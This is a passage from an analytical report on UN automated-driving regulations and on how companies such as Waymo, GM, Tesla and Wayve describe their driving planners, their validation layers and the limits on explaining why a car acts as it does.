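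United Nations negotiators developed new rules for automated driving in two forms side by side, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, so that technical requirements would match across countries (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026).

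The UN Regulation is still a draft, according to a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), the draft technical regulation requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, a safety management system, tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and monitoring after release. The draft doesn't set numerical performance limits or require any specific technology. In a similar account recorded with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on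 strict pass-or-fail tests.

Sidley quotes a requirement that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. A side output's detection score covers only detection. A direct policy has no detection score, but if it stops for cyclists in every test, the company can argue that it must have detected them.

The draft's data-recording rules come closest to requiring explanations. The car must store safety-related data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply information that helps people interpret it. This could help investigators a great deal. Yet a direct policy could presumably comply by storing its sensor data, speed and planned path, because the summary contains no requirement to plan from anything a person can read.

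The term "traceability" in these discussions may also mislead readers who expect it to concern the car's reasoning. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, an index of the drafting documents, lists a Canadian paper from November 2025 called "Verification of traceability of safety claims". In safety engineering, traceability usually means that an assessor can follow each claim to its supporting evidence. A company could link every claim about a direct policy to a test report without being able to explain why the car braked.

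Official guidance on applying the rules may settle some of this, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was still a draft when the working party was due to consider it in September. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes adding that a manufacturer should explain its method for determining that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It could do so by comparing the car with a model of such a driver or by describing how the car should behave. In British law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark of careful and competent human drivers and doesn't prescribe how a planner should work inside.

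In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley notes that no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, though companies may follow it to sell cars in several markets.

Consumer Reports warns that combining safety cases with self-certification could turn them into "unreviewed self-attestations" unless NHTSA or an independent expert assesses the arguments. This concern also applies to readable planners. A company can publish a high detection score without mentioning that its planner doesn't use the detections, and an outside assessor would have to know to ask whether it does.

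Consumer Reports also lists what American crash reports should contain, including whether the car had left its design domain, whether a system had failed, and whether a remote operator was involved. The list doesn't include the car's internal record of the scene. For the Tempe crash in the previous section, such a report would have established that something went wrong without revealing the rule that discarded the woman's tracking history.

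### What the companies say

Developers disagree about how much structure a safe planner needs, and each has a commercial reason to favour its own answer. Their descriptions show what they say they have built, but provide much less evidence that one design is safer than another.

#### Waymo and GM

Waymo says its model passes learned embeddings, which are unlabelled lists of numbers, between its components, and trains the whole system end to end. The model also produces structured representations, including objects and a map of the road. Both kinds of output feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's paths. The objects are therefore at most part of what determines the path, because information about a cyclist can also reach the World Decoder through the embeddings.

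Waymo says its structured outputs also allow validation while the car is driving, and that a separate layer checks each path the model generates. In August 2026, Waymo added that this layer compares paths with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The company describes the layer as both independent and "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning.

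This resembles the run-time checkers described earlier, but it is "AI-based", which changes what the safety case needs. Engineers can prove things about a simple checker because they know exactly what it will do. If part of the checker is a trained network, the company also needs evidence about that network's errors. Neither Waymo post includes such evidence.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. According to the December post, the World Decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, one perception error could affect both the path and the check. The post doesn't say whether the layer has other information that would catch such an error.

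The same concern applies to Waymo's testing. Waymo uses a second AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation, because it says its driving system would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo says it builds the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned that a person could be trapped under a car, the simulator may not produce such a scene and the Critic may not recognise one. Waymo also uses human experts in its release decisions, and they may catch some of what these systems miss.

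Waymo's staff argue that their system's structure helps with validation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the perception module found them all. This supports the sub-claim on perception but doesn't cover the embeddings, which have no stated meaning to check. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter that the company wants embeddings anyway because nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

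Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, went further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Neither the interview nor the accompanying post gives the bar or the test results behind his statement. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt also favour a company with its head start. Public trust is another motive. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the December post followed several deadly incidents involving pets, though a Waymo spokesperson said it wasn't a response to bad press.

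General Motors, Cruise's parent company at the time of the San Francisco crash, has described a similar design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs GM's work on onboard autonomy, says that the path generator receives unlabelled embeddings as well as readable tracks and maps. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

Agarwal claims that the readable outputs make behavior explainable to engineers and regulators and make it clearer which component caused a failure. This is plausible for failures that show up in the tracks or the map. If the tracks and map are both right but the path is still wrong, the cause may be in the embeddings, where it won't be visible in the log. Agarwal criticises end-to-end planners with guardrails because their internal processes remain hard to interpret, but the embeddings in his own design have the same problem.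 The post gives no measurements of debugging time, crash rates or how strongly the path depends on the tracks.

#### Tesla, Wayve and others

Understanding AI quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, as saying that Tesla used to work on a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". This supports the case for modular systems, and it is more credible than similar praise from Waymo or GM because Tesla has no obvious commercial reason to concede it. It is still one engineer's recollection, without any figures.

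Elluswamy said Tesla moved away from that approach because it was hard to write human values into code. For example, engineers would have to decide how much to inconvenience an oncoming driver to give a cyclist more room. This is a strong objection to hand-written rules, but P3 learns the weights for such trade-offs from human driving while keeping a readable occupancy map. The difficulty of coding values is therefore not enough reason to remove a readable bottleneck. A better reason would be that the bottleneck loses information.

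Wayve, a British company, trains one large model for the entire driving task and argues that this makes adapting to new cities easier. Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system" but could not find out what it does. The sub-system might be a run-time checker or just a source of extra features for the main network, and these would support very different claims in a safety case.

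The labels that companies and journalists use can hide these differences. Axios groups Waabi with Tesla and Wayve as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. But QuAD, published by Waabi's researchers in 2024, scores paths using readable occupancy predictions. The published planner may not be the one in Waabi's vehicles. The researchers who developed RSS and the argument for semantic abstraction work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, but anyone can check their mathematics.

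Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, said on a podcast that the field hasn't agreed whether one component would be better than several. A safety assessor would learn more from a dependence test than from a company's choice of label. Sidley says that under the draft UN rules, authorities could require additional tests to support a company's safety claims. An authority could ask Waymo or GM to delete a cyclist from the structured objects but not the embeddings, then delete it from both. The company would report how far the path moved each time. The authority could also ask whether the run-time check still rejected a path through the cyclist when only the planner's information had changed. Neither company's post includes such a result.
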